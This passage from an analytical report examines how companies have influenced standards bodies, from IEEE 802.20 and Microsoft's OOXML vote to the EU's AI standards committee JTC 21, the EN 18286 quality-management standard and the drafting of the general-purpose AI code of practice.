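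In January 2006 the group narrowed its choice to a joint proposal from Qualcomm and Kyocera, according to Urgent Communications' *A Battle Royale* (2006). An Intel engineer complained that 20 or more consultants in the group appeared to be voting improperly as a bloc. The proposal won majorities in March and again in May. Fierce Network, a trade publication, repeated an unattributed estimate that Qualcomm held two-thirds to three-quarters of the votes.

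The IEEE's standards board had been looking into the 802.20 group for months. In *Update on IEEE 802.20* (2006), the board's chair, Steve Mills, reproduced a May memo warning that disclosures of "true affiliations" had been materially incomplete and that the group had "become dominated". On 8 June the board suspended all of the group's work. In *Status of 802.20* (2006), Mills referred more cautiously to possible "dominance", and added that the group lacked transparency and had become far more contentious than was normal at the IEEE.

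The chair of 802.20, Jerry Upton, had also misinformed its members before an important vote. In September 2005 he presented a revised procedure for choosing a technology and indicated the changes were not significant. The IEEE's appeal panel compared the two versions and found material changes. The group's rules also required a motion to be available for at least four hours of meeting time before a vote, and this one had not been. *IEEE Standard 802.20 Appeal Panel Decision* (2006) upheld an earlier order for the group to vote again, because members had probably not known what they were approving.

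Upton was a consultant who listed Qualcomm among his affiliations. Two of the three people who brought the original complaint against him worked for Motorola, and the third was a consultant who named Motorola as his affiliation. The first appeal panel had refused to restart the whole selection because, it said, the three had done too little work on a proposal of their own. Upton suggested that the WiMAX companies might be trying to disrupt 802.20. Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* reports that Qualcomm made a similar accusation and that Motorola replied that it only wanted the group to follow IEEE policy.

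IEEE 802's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* (2006) told supervisors to look for companies that used their dominance to force a standard through or that deliberately blocked one. The IEEE's standards board replaced all the officers of the 802.20 group and dissolved its ballot groups so that new ones could be formed, according to Converge Digest's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20 Broadband Wireless Standard Forward* (2006). The board also required participants to disclose, at every meeting, anyone who had directly or indirectly requested, paid for or sponsored their participation.

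The new disclosure rule revealed ties to Qualcomm. An earlier IEEE list of voters names two consultants only under their own firm, TMG. Both name Qualcomm in IEEE's *802.20 Declarations of Affiliation*, an undated list of about 195 people. Of these, 23 worked for Qualcomm, and another ten were self-employed or worked elsewhere but declared Qualcomm as their affiliation. A list of employers alone would have left out almost a third of the people linked to the company. JTC 21's internal platform does not even name employers.

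The 33 people linked to Qualcomm made up about 17% of that list, far below the share reported in the trade press. The two figures are hard to compare because some people on the list may not have had a vote, and the list may have changed after the suspension.

In July 2007 the committee supervising 802.20 went further and gave each company or other organisation a single vote, however many people it sent. The committee used members' declarations and other information to decide which members to group together. By June 2008 the IEEE had approved an 802.20 standard and one committee member was proposing to restore individual voting, according to the email discussion in *Motion to return 802.20 to individual voting rights* (2008).

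### Microsoft's document format at ISO

Office Open XML (OOXML) is the file format Microsoft developed for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. ISO had already approved a competing open format, OpenDocument, in 2006. Approval for OOXML was likely to help Microsoft win government contracts, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008). Microsoft gave its specification to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as a standard and submitted it to ISO and IEC in December 2006. Ecma used a fast-track procedure, under which national standards bodies vote on a text that industry has already written.

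Companies could then try to influence each country's vote. In Sweden, a working group of the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) made the decision, and any organisation could join the group for a fee. As many as 23 new members joined shortly before the vote, some only the day before, according to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007). The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007) reported that the group backed OOXML on 27 August 2007 by 25 votes to 6, with three abstentions. Many of the new members were Microsoft business partners that had taken no part in the earlier discussions.

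A Microsoft employee had emailed two partners to ask them to take part in the Swedish vote. Jason Matusow, Microsoft's standards director, admitted in a blog post titled *Open XML* that the email had mentioned marketing activities and extra support. He said that the employee had withdrawn it within hours, that Microsoft had told SIS, the Swedish standards body, about it, and that it had not affected the vote. BetaNews reported that another Microsoft manager had told Computerworld the offer included money, though the manager implied that none had been paid.

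Matusow's main defence was that everyone was recruiting. IBM had called many of the same companies to urge them to vote no, and Google, which opposed the format, had also joined SIS late. Joining late, he said, was "completely within the rules". This fairly answers the charge that Microsoft alone had behaved badly, but it makes the Swedish procedure look worse, because the result depended on which company had more business partners to call.

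Three days after the vote, the SIS board annulled it because it had information that one participant had voted more than once, according to a translation of its statement published by OS2World (2007). The board insisted that it was not taking a position on the format. There was no time for another vote, so Sweden abstained at ISO. One extra vote could not have reversed the 25 to 6 result. The late recruitment could have, but SIS did not annul the vote on that ground because the rules allowed it.

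Countries also joined late. Votes by participating members of the joint ISO and IEC committee count towards both conditions for approval, while other countries' votes count towards only one. In the six months after OOXML entered the fast track, the number of participating members rose from 30 to 41, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Critics*. *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* (2007) reported that nine of the 11 newcomers voted for OOXML, one voted against and one abstained.

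Even so, the format failed both conditions in September 2007, the first by a wide margin and the second narrowly. Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007) reproduced the result, and ISO (2008) announced the second one the following April, after countries had been given a chance to change their votes:

| Condition | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| At least two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour | 53% | 75% |
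| No more than a quarter of all national votes against | 26% | 14% |

Microsoft's *Ecma Office Open XML Document Format Appears to Win Approval* (2008) cited the 86% of national votes in favour as evidence of extremely broad support. ISO attributed the change in votes to a week-long meeting in Geneva that February, where delegates dealt with the 3,500 comments countries had sent with their first votes. They discussed priorities such as accessibility and date formats, and the revisions persuaded enough countries to withdraw their objections.

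The new participating members may not have decided the second ballot. A vote of 24 to 8, for example, would give the 75% in the table. If the newcomers cast nine of those yes votes and one of the noes, as they had in the first ballot, the other members voted 15 to 7 in favor, or 68%, just above the two-thirds required. Not all nine kept supporting the format, since Venezuela later appealed against its approval. But seven of the nine, including Venezuela, did not vote in a later ballot, according to *Name’n and Shame’n Where the Credit is Due*, which suggests that they had joined for this one decision.

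### The appeals against OOXML

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. South Africa objected that the Geneva meeting had discussed only 67 of Ecma's 1,027 responses to the comments and had voted on the rest without discussion. It compared this to writing a blank cheque for whoever wrote the text. It also complained that large multinationals could influence many national bodies, whose bloc votes then overrode legitimate objections from other countries.

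The heads of ISO and IEC recommended rejecting all four appeals, in a memo that the website Groklaw transcribed in *OOXML Appeals* (2008). They answered that every country had been free to raise its priorities in Geneva, and that the delegates had approved the voting method by 29 votes to none, with two abstentions. Some countries had complained, correctly, that they never saw a final text before deciding, but the fast-track rules did not require one. Brazil had no right to appeal because it was not a participating member, and India had asked for a remedy unrelated to the decision.

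Venezuela had argued that large multinationals dominated the process and that countries had too little time to analyse the material. The heads replied that the procedures had been followed and that anything else was a matter for the national bodies, which had expressed their judgement by voting. This does not really answer the complaint about influence, because if companies had swayed the national votes, those votes could not show that the process was sound. But national bodies decide for themselves how to vote, and ISO's procedures gave its leaders no obvious way to judge whether a country had reached its position fairly.

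According to *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008), an appeal needed the support of two-thirds of the members of ISO's and IEC's technical boards to proceed, and none got it. ISO and IEC promised to use the experience to improve their procedures. Six countries, including South Africa, publicly questioned ISO's relevance afterwards. EDRi's *OOXML adopted as a new standard by ISO* (2008) reported that the European Commission had meanwhile asked several national standards bodies about alleged irregularities. The standard survived, and OOXML is the only one of the four cases in which the winning side kept everything it had won.

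### How typical are these fights?

Open fights of this kind seem to be rare. ISO had more than 17,000 standards in 2008, and few people outside the relevant industries have heard of any dispute over most of them. The appeals page of IEEE 802, the committee that oversees 802.20 and the Wi-Fi groups, listed only seven appeals when it was last updated in January 2017. Four came from 802.20, and another followed a later complaint of dominance in 802.11ax, a Wi-Fi standard. But an appeal takes time and money, and a company that wins by ordinary means gives nobody grounds for one.

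*Technological Choice in Voluntary Standards Committees* (Weiss and Sirbu, 1990) examined committees choosing between competing technologies and tested which characteristics of each side predicted the winner. Proposals did better when larger firms supported them and when their supporters submitted more written contributions. Supporters' market share helped if they bought the products, but not if they sold them. The winning side also tended to give more weight to market considerations, relative to technical ones, than the losing side did.

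The result for written contributions fits the earlier suspicion that companies gain more influence from drafting than from voting. It also has an innocent explanation, since a firm with a well-developed technology has more to write about. Either way, a small organisation with a good argument is at a disadvantage if it cannot afford to keep producing documents.

Timothy Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which works by consensus and writes many of the standards the internet runs on. Its standards took increasingly long to finish between 1993 and 2003, as the internet changed from an academic network into a commercial one. Simcoe measured the commercial stakes in each working group by how many of its participants came from companies rather than universities and similar organisations. He compared proposed standards with documents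 from the same body that were not standards and so gave companies less to fight over. Greater commercial involvement was associated with longer delays specifically for the standards, and Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from those standards.

If commercial groups had simply taken on harder technical problems, both kinds of document should have slowed. The comparison therefore makes conflict over money a more convincing explanation than complexity alone, though it does not rule out every other cause.

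In Simcoe's account, a standards committee can be slow even when no company wants delay, because each company holds out for a version that suits it. The slow progress of Europe's AI standards is therefore weak evidence that companies were stalling on purpose, even though the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties saved them money. The delay could also have come from conflict among companies that all wanted a standard, or from the shortage of experts that the Commission blamed.

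### When no competitor has a reason to object

All four disputes were mainly contests between companies. Steel makers fought a plastics firm, one boiler supplier fought another, Qualcomm fought Intel and Motorola, and Microsoft fought IBM and Google. Each time, the losing side had experts who understood what had happened and enough at stake to pay for an appeal or a lawsuit. The public learned about the tactics largely because competitors complained.

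Safety rules can also lead every company to want the same weak clause. If 20 vendors of hiring software help to write a standard, one might want to require a test that it has patented, or all 20 might want to drop a requirement for outside testing.

| | One vendor wants its patented test | All 20 vendors want no outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses | The other 19 vendors, who must pay for a licence | Job applicants whom faulty software rejects |
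| Do the losers know? | Yes, their experts are in the room | Rarely, since few applicants learn why they were rejected |
| What the vendor or vendors must do | Recruit allies, pack a meeting or mislead members | Very little, because the experts already agree |
| What outsiders see | Late joiners, bloc votes and appeals | An ordinary consensus |

The shared interest is harder to detect partly because it requires no unusual behaviour. The steel makers recruited 230 people because they expected to lose the vote. If most of the association's members had already worked for steel companies, the vote would have gone the same way without any recruits, and a court would have had nothing to examine. Similarly, twenty vendors can share an interest in opposing outside testing without discussing it, because each can work out that the tests cost money.

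Researchers could compare drug advisers who had ties to one company with colleagues who had none, and Weiss and Sirbu could compare winning proposals with losing ones. When every company on a committee agrees, the votes allow no such comparison. The agreement may also be honest and correct, and an outsider would need the same kind of expertise as the companies to tell.

The legal remedies also fit this case poorly. Allied Tube and ASME lost in court because they had damaged a competitor's business, and the competitor could show a jury how many sales it had lost. A rejected job applicant would struggle to show that the software was at fault, and would find it even harder to show that a missing clause in a standard was to blame.

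Companies seldom agree completely, and their disagreements can expose a weak clause. If a standard for hiring software dropped its requirement for outside tests, the firms that sell those tests would lose business. A vendor that already pays for them might want its competitors to bear the same cost, and an employer that buys the software may want assurance that it won't be sued for discrimination. A committee that includes these firms is more likely to hear an objection, but the firms would be defending their own interests, which only sometimes match those of job applicants.

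For 802.20, the IEEE gave each company one vote, so no company could gain votes by sending more people. But if 20 vendors and two consumer groups each had one vote on the hiring standard, the vendors could still drop the tests by 20 votes to 2. Only a limit on the vendors' combined votes would change that result.

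## Who is writing Europe's AI standards?

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, so outsiders can only estimate how many work for AI companies. The two main estimates differ on whether industry has a majority.

The committee's membership matters partly because of what it has to decide. *Bias baked in*, an investigation published by Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025, cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to show that products respect fundamental rights. Earlier standards covered questions such as how easily a toy catches fire, which toy makers know a lot about. But a vendor's engineers have no special knowledge of how much bias against women is acceptable in a hiring program.

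### Two counts that disagree

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles. It added people whom other members had clearly described in posts as taking part, and a few more from conference pages and similar sources, for a total of 143 names.

| Type of organisation | People identified | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
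| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together supplied 78 people, or 55%. The group could not confirm that everyone who claimed membership was a member, though several people involved in the committee thought the list looked accurate.

The European Commission did not dispute the general picture at first. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and described this as a natural feature of highly technical standards. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200 and said that official figures did not exist yet.

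Thirteen months later, however, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness had launched on 14 March 2025. The task group posted the results on the committee's internal platform, which the public cannot open. The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman the exact share or how many experts had answered.

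The number of replies could matter a great deal. Suppose 100 of 200 members replied, and 55 of those who replied came from outside industry. The non-industry share of the whole committee could then be anywhere from 27.5%, if the other 100 members all worked for companies, to 77.5%, if none of them did. People who care about inclusiveness may also be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it.

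The Commission's earlier statement also had a weak basis. The members' list does not name employers, so officials cannot simply have counted the company employees on it. They may have relied on what they saw in meetings.

Much of the disagreement could come from how each count treated consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with the companies. If all 24 consultants in its sample had described themselves as independents in the questionnaire, 89 of the 143 people sampled, or 62%, would have been outside industry. The Ombudsman had asked for a separate figure for private consultancies, but the Commission did not supply one. The membership may also have changed between the counts, since the Commission had been urging public authorities to join.

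### How far the true share could differ

If the committee had exactly 200 members, including all 143 identified people, the industry side would have between 78 and 135 of them. It would have 78 if none of the remaining 57 members worked for companies or consultancies, and 135 if all of them did.

| Where consultants count | Lowest possible industry share | Highest possible industry share | Share if the missing 57 resemble the 143 |
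|---|---|---|---|
| With industry | 39% (78 of 200) | 67.5% (135 of 200) | 55% |
| Outside industry | 27% (54 of 200) | 55.5% (111 of 200) | 38% |

If consultants count as industry, the other experts can only have a majority if at most 21 of the 57 missing people work for companies or consultancies. That would be 37% of them, compared with 55% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found. A gap that large is quite possible, because consultants can attract clients by advertising their committee work on LinkedIn, while civil servants have little to gain from doing so. The group saw no reason to assume such a bias, but its method cannot rule one out.

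The limits would be wider for a larger committee. With 250 members, the industry side's share could be between 31% and 74%. Industry and its consultants probably make up about half of JTC 21, but the published evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

### Members who write and members who watch

Corporate Europe Observatory mainly complains about a few very large technology companies, but they do not stand out much in its headcount. More than half of the 54 corporate representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter worked for American firms, which is about 13 people, or 9% of everyone identified. The large companies tended to send more people, however. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, while most European companies had one.

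The argument that these companies dominate therefore depends on how active they are. An official on one national AI committee told the group that dozens of people may formally belong, but about twenty follow the work and at most five write the standards. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, even when non-profits "mobilise everything they can". One expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

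Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, described how companies with resources can shape the text of a standard. A working group often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, testing hiring software can submit it, and the discussion starts from there. The company has a reason to want a standard close to its own policy, because complying would cost it little. This fits Weiss and Sirbu's finding that proposals did better when their supporters submitted more written contributions.

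Groups other than companies also hold some influential positions. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation that represents small firms, convenes Working Group 2, which handles the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. That post may carry more influence than several ordinary seats, because a convenor judges when a group has reached consensus. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the drafting. They were less sure of their influence on the votes, which the national standards bodies cast.

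### One employer, several countries

A few national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, which is firmer evidence than LinkedIn profiles. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three of these lists and found that industry had more than half of the seats on each committee. Civil society had 4% of the members on the French committee and two of 89 on the British one. The Dutch committee had 52 listed members, 30 of them from industry, and included more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations.

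Industry therefore seems to have a clearer majority on these national committees than on JTC 21 itself. These three countries may not be typical of the 34 with national bodies in CEN and CENELEC, and Britain's vote does not count in the separate tally of EEA members. But France has one of the largest votes, and its committee included several participants from Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM, possibly several from each.

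Shrishak said that in a large company's position he would send his best people to Germany and France and then "echo everywhere". Having staff in several countries can also help a company at the drafting stage. One anonymous expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions, until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said she had seen a company's employee defend a comment from a colleague who was representing another country.

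Participants in JTC 21's meetings hear only a speaker's name and country, which could mislead a convenor even if everyone follows the rules. If seven of the 20 experts drafting the hiring standard come from different countries but work for the same vendor, the convenor may conclude that opposition to outside testing is widespread. Their agreement would seem much less significant if their name badges showed their employer.

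It is even harder to tell whom consultants represent. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee, and neither they nor smaller consultancies have to declare publicly who is paying them. People involved in the work suggested to Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. This is the Observatory's weakest claim because it named no company that had done so, but under the current disclosure rules the practice would stay hidden if it existed. In the IEEE's 802.20 group, similar ties to Qualcomm came out only after the IEEE forced members to say who sponsored them.

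Company employees also lead some of the national delegations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed and may not depart from it, but has some leeway in how to present it. "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object," one JTC 21 expert said. Heads of delegation also tend to be people with time to attend meetings, so their opinions carry weight while the national committee is deciding its position.

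The Irish national body and Microsoft co-hosted JTC 21's plenary meeting in February 2024 at Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. When asked whether the Dublin meeting involved a conflict of interest, the European Commission answered that the host national body chooses the venue and that a university had hosted the next meeting, in Bath. Hosting probably creates goodwill at most, and it is evidence that the companies had access to the committee, but not that any clause changed as a result.

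### First drafts carried over from ISO

JTC 21 based some of its standards on existing international ones. A progress chart it published in 2024 showed that more than a third of its standards in development were highly or very highly similar to ISO and IEC standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those international standards, and six of the seven editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM.

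European standards bodies routinely reuse international standards. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of ISO or IEC texts, and the agreements between the organisations give priority to international work if it meets European legal needs. A firm that sells in 50 countries saves money by following one standard everywhere, and its customers may benefit too. But this reuse also means that some of the important drafting happens in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 when the group investigated, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA convened some of its working groups. The four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment have a right to take part in European standards work but no vote. They have no automatic right to attend at ISO, and attending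 would roughly double their costs.

An expert who sat on both committees said one weakness of the international drafts, for Europe's purposes, was that they contained many recommendations and few requirements. A clause stating that a vendor *should* test its hiring software for discrimination is a recommendation. Only a requirement, worded with *shall*, can support a presumption of conformity. The expert blamed lobbying, because requirements cost industry money. Another, more innocent explanation is that ISO writes for countries with very different laws and may find it easier to agree on advice.

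The other weakness was ISO's definition of risk, which, by the expert's account, would have let a company balance harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profits. Nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition until it came up in JTC 21, where the standards had to support a law. This suggests the European committee's broader membership and its contact with the Commission helped.

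### The dispute over quality management

The definition of risk was also central to the clearest conflict in JTC 21 so far, which was over how a provider should organise its quality management. ISO and IEC had published an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. The expert who sat on both committees recalled "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for the AI Act as well. A company that had already adopted it would then have had little more to do.

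Others on JTC 21 objected that ISO/IEC 42001 was the wrong kind of document. Hallensleben explained that it deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post on the draft standard, that in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office signalled that the ISO standard did not completely match the Act as passed. The committee eventually agreed to write its own standard. It went through the ISO text line by line, kept what fitted and departed from it where the Act required something else.

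A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 also edited the European replacement. This looks bad, since an editor has some influence over wording. But someone who knows the old text thoroughly is well placed to adapt it, and an editor must keep to what the group has agreed. Without a record of who proposed which changes, outsiders cannot tell how she used the position.

The argument delayed the start of work by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of stalling to keep the work at ISO. They offered no direct evidence, and a company that sincerely wanted ISO/IEC 42001 would have caused the same delay.

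JTC 21's own standard became EN 18286, and the Commission cited it in October 2026. This was a defeat for the companies that had wanted ISO/IEC 42001 to carry the presumption of conformity instead.

### What the rejected standard would have left out

Comparing the two standards with the Act gives a rough test of the outcome. In a July 2026 presentation, BSI (2026) listed several requirements in Article 17 of the Act and what ISO/IEC 42001 offers for each.

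| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers, according to BSI |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
| Design checks and testing for each AI system | Requirements for the general process, with controls the company can select |
| Procedures for managing data | Controls the company can select |
| Monitoring of the product after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
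| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing |

A vendor of hiring software could therefore have followed ISO/IEC 42001 without having a procedure for reporting serious incidents to a regulator. It could also have evaluated its own performance without monitoring what happened to the applicants its software ranked. If the Commission had accepted the ISO standard for the whole of Article 17, the presumption of conformity would have covered duties that the standard did not mention.

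BSI sells EN 18286, so it has a commercial reason to stress how much the standard adds to ISO/IEC 42001. Its comparison is still plausible, because ISO wrote its standard for organisations worldwide and published it before the Act was final. BSI recommends using EN 18286 alongside ISO/IEC 42001 rather than as a replacement.

The result counts against the strongest version of the capture argument, that large technology companies control JTC 21. If they did, they should have been able to keep a text that one of their employees had edited and that they had pushed for over a year. But the Commission had made clear that it would not accept that text, so the committee had to write a different one to get a harmonised standard at all. The episode is therefore better evidence that the Commission's review works, at least when a draft plainly fails to cover what the law requires, than that the committee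 can resist pressure by itself.

The comparison also gives little indication of how strict EN 18286 is. A standard can have a section for every duty in Article 17 and still require very little in each. For instance, it could require a procedure for data management without specifying how representative the data must be. Hallensleben acknowledged that standards bodies tend to specify processes more than outcomes, and that this can make outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak said a company that takes every prescribed step to detect and reduce bias in its data "can tick all the boxes" and comply with the law while its system still discriminates.

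Some of that weakness comes from the Act. The Commission reviews standards against a checklist that calls for requirements on a product's design and properties and advises against requirements on a company's competence or resources. But a quality management standard can hardly avoid covering how a company organises itself, because Article 17 requires it to. It would therefore be unfair to blame the committee for this standard's emphasis on procedure, though the criticism would be fairer for the standards on accuracy or data quality, where the committee could set measurable limits.

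The consumer organisation ANEC has praised the standard, saying in a statement on CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it expects consumers to get stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. This praise is more informative than a vendor's because ANEC represents the public, but ANEC's experts worked on the text from the beginning and may view it more favourably for that reason.

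A more revealing test would compare the draft of October 2025 with the version adopted nine months later, because JTC 21 revised the text in between, after national bodies had commented on it. If the revisions mostly turned "shall" into "should", or narrowed which systems a clause covered, that would suggest companies had succeeded in weakening the standard. The comparison would still not show who had asked for each change, because CEN and CENELEC keep the working documents confidential.

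### The shortcuts of October 2025

By the autumn of 2025, the Commission was more worried about delay than about the choice of text. It had urged CEN and CENELEC to act, and in October their technical boards approved the small drafting group and the skipping of formal votes described earlier. Companies needed the standards before the Act's high-risk duties applied, which was then scheduled for August 2026.

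The small drafting group is the more troubling measure for anyone concerned about industry influence. Restricting it to experts who were already active favours those who could afford to take part earlier. A consumer group that had just gained access to the documents after nine months of trying would have been too late. But civil society experts were among the most active in the working groups, so a well-chosen small group need not consist of company employees. A few intensive meetings may also cost a poor organisation less than another two years of ordinary ones. The effect on industry influence depends largely on who chose the members and whether the full working groups could reopen the text the small group had written.

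Skipping the formal vote creates a different problem. Normally, a country that votes yes at the enquiry while asking for changes sees how the committee responded before it votes again. Under the shortcut, it votes only once, before it sees the response. If it expects the committee to ignore its comments, it can vote no, but that could delay a standard it broadly supports. It will be tempted to vote yes and hope that the next version is better.

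EN 18286 went through a formal vote, so it did not use this shortcut. A summary on Longterm Wiki links the shortcut to standards due in the last quarter of 2026, which would be the later ones in the series.

Judging by the dates for EN 18286, the shortcut saves at most a few months per standard. The formal vote on that standard closed 20 weeks after the enquiry did, and revising the text took up some of that time. By comparison, the argument over ISO/IEC 42001 alone had used up more than a year. The case for the shortcuts has also weakened since the boards adopted them, because legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest. A standard that goes through a formal vote in early 2027 would still arrive in time.

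### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted more openness about the experts and their work, and it wanted the Commission to do more to balance the interests represented. That September, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry with a letter to the Commission. She sent a list of questions and asked to inspect the Commission's documents, promising not to show the complainant anything confidential without permission (Anjinho, 2025).

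The inquiry showed that the Commission claims to know little about the committee's membership. Earlier that year, the campaigners had asked it for experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied that the responsible department did not receive the minutes "directly" and held no documents that showed affiliations. Yet in January it had told the same group that JTC 21 uploads the minutes of each meeting, with the participants, to an internal platform. Five officials from the unit that supervises the Act and several of their colleagues can open the committee's folders there. Both accounts may be accurate, since the Commission may not legally count as holding a file that it can only read on somebody else's platform. But its officials can consult records that the public cannot obtain from them. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission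 to review its reply, but did not.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote again to the Commission's president, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors JTC 21, but found that important questions about transparency remained, including whether the public has a right to see documents from the drafting stage. The Commission had argued that the Court's 2024 ruling on finished standards could not create such a right. Anjinho read the ruling as leaving the question open, because the Court had not considered minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss this and whether the Commission had any legal means of making the standards bodies more open.

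Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's part in the process. The Commission also meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, the Ombudsman found. Anjinho nonetheless stressed that such important procedures should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

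The decision clears the Commission, the only party Anjinho could investigate. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her remit, and she did not rule on whether companies have too much influence over JTC 21. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission. The finding about meaningful review has some support in the record, since the Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and, in February 2025, had criticised all the committee's drafts. But the Commission cannot tell from a finished text whether a stricter clause was removed during drafting, and the people who would know are obliged not to disclose who was present.

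The Commission could get better information through its request for the AI standards, which already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have secured effective participation by small firms and groups that represent society. The Commission could ask them to include the number of experts by employer and by funding source, and then publish the figures. That would settle the argument over the two counts without naming anyone.

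## Who shaped the EU code of practice for AI models?

At JTC 21, company employees help write the standards that their employers will follow. For the code of practice for general-purpose models, the Commission instead had independent experts write the text, while companies, campaigners and academics could only comment on it. If companies gain influence mainly by writing first drafts, this should have protected the code fairly well. Campaigners say that companies weakened it anyway. All the drafts are public, so outsiders can check that claim more thoroughly than they could check a similar claim about any European AI standard.

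### Thirteen unpaid drafters

In its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, invited academics and other independent experts to volunteer as chairs. It chose them for their expertise, their ability to run a large process, and their independence. Under the call, candidates could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and had to declare any direct or indirect interests.

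The office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They led four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Drafts followed in November, December and March, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters received 427 submissions before they started writing, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

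The Commission has rejected a similar rule for JTC 21, arguing that the committee needs industry's expertise. Yet for the code it found 13 qualified people without disqualifying interests, and they could still consult companies to draw on their knowledge. A standards committee needs many more experts, but its editors and convenors could perhaps meet the same test.

The rule had gaps. It did not exclude former industry employees, and the AI Office said only that it "might" publish the chairs' declarations. The chairs of the safety groups said they had industry experience. They also worked without pay, although the office expected weekly work and some intensive periods over eight months. Few people can do that unless an employer or funder supports them, so it matters who paid their salaries.

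### Separate workshops for providers

Anyone the AI Office admitted could comment in writing and attend the working groups. Providers of general-purpose models could also meet the chairs in separate workshops during every drafting round. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified this by saying that the code is mainly for providers. Article 56 of the AI Act partly supports that view, since it lets the AI Office invite all providers to help draw up the code, while civil society groups and academics "may support the process". The chairs also had a practical reason to talk to providers, because few other people have tested the largest models and know what a requirement would involve.

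The workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to give everyone high-level minutes, but other participants would have learned from them only what providers had argued, not which company had argued it.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, described the access everyone else had. Participants in the ordinary meetings submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves, and the deadline to request a speaking slot sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and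 looked them up afterwards to find allies.

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were outnumbered. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations, and the investigation's figures imply that a little over 30 of them, 15 of them American, were on the reported list for the provider workshops. But a provider could explain its objection to the chairs in person and answer their questions, while a campaign group's written comment was one of several hundred.

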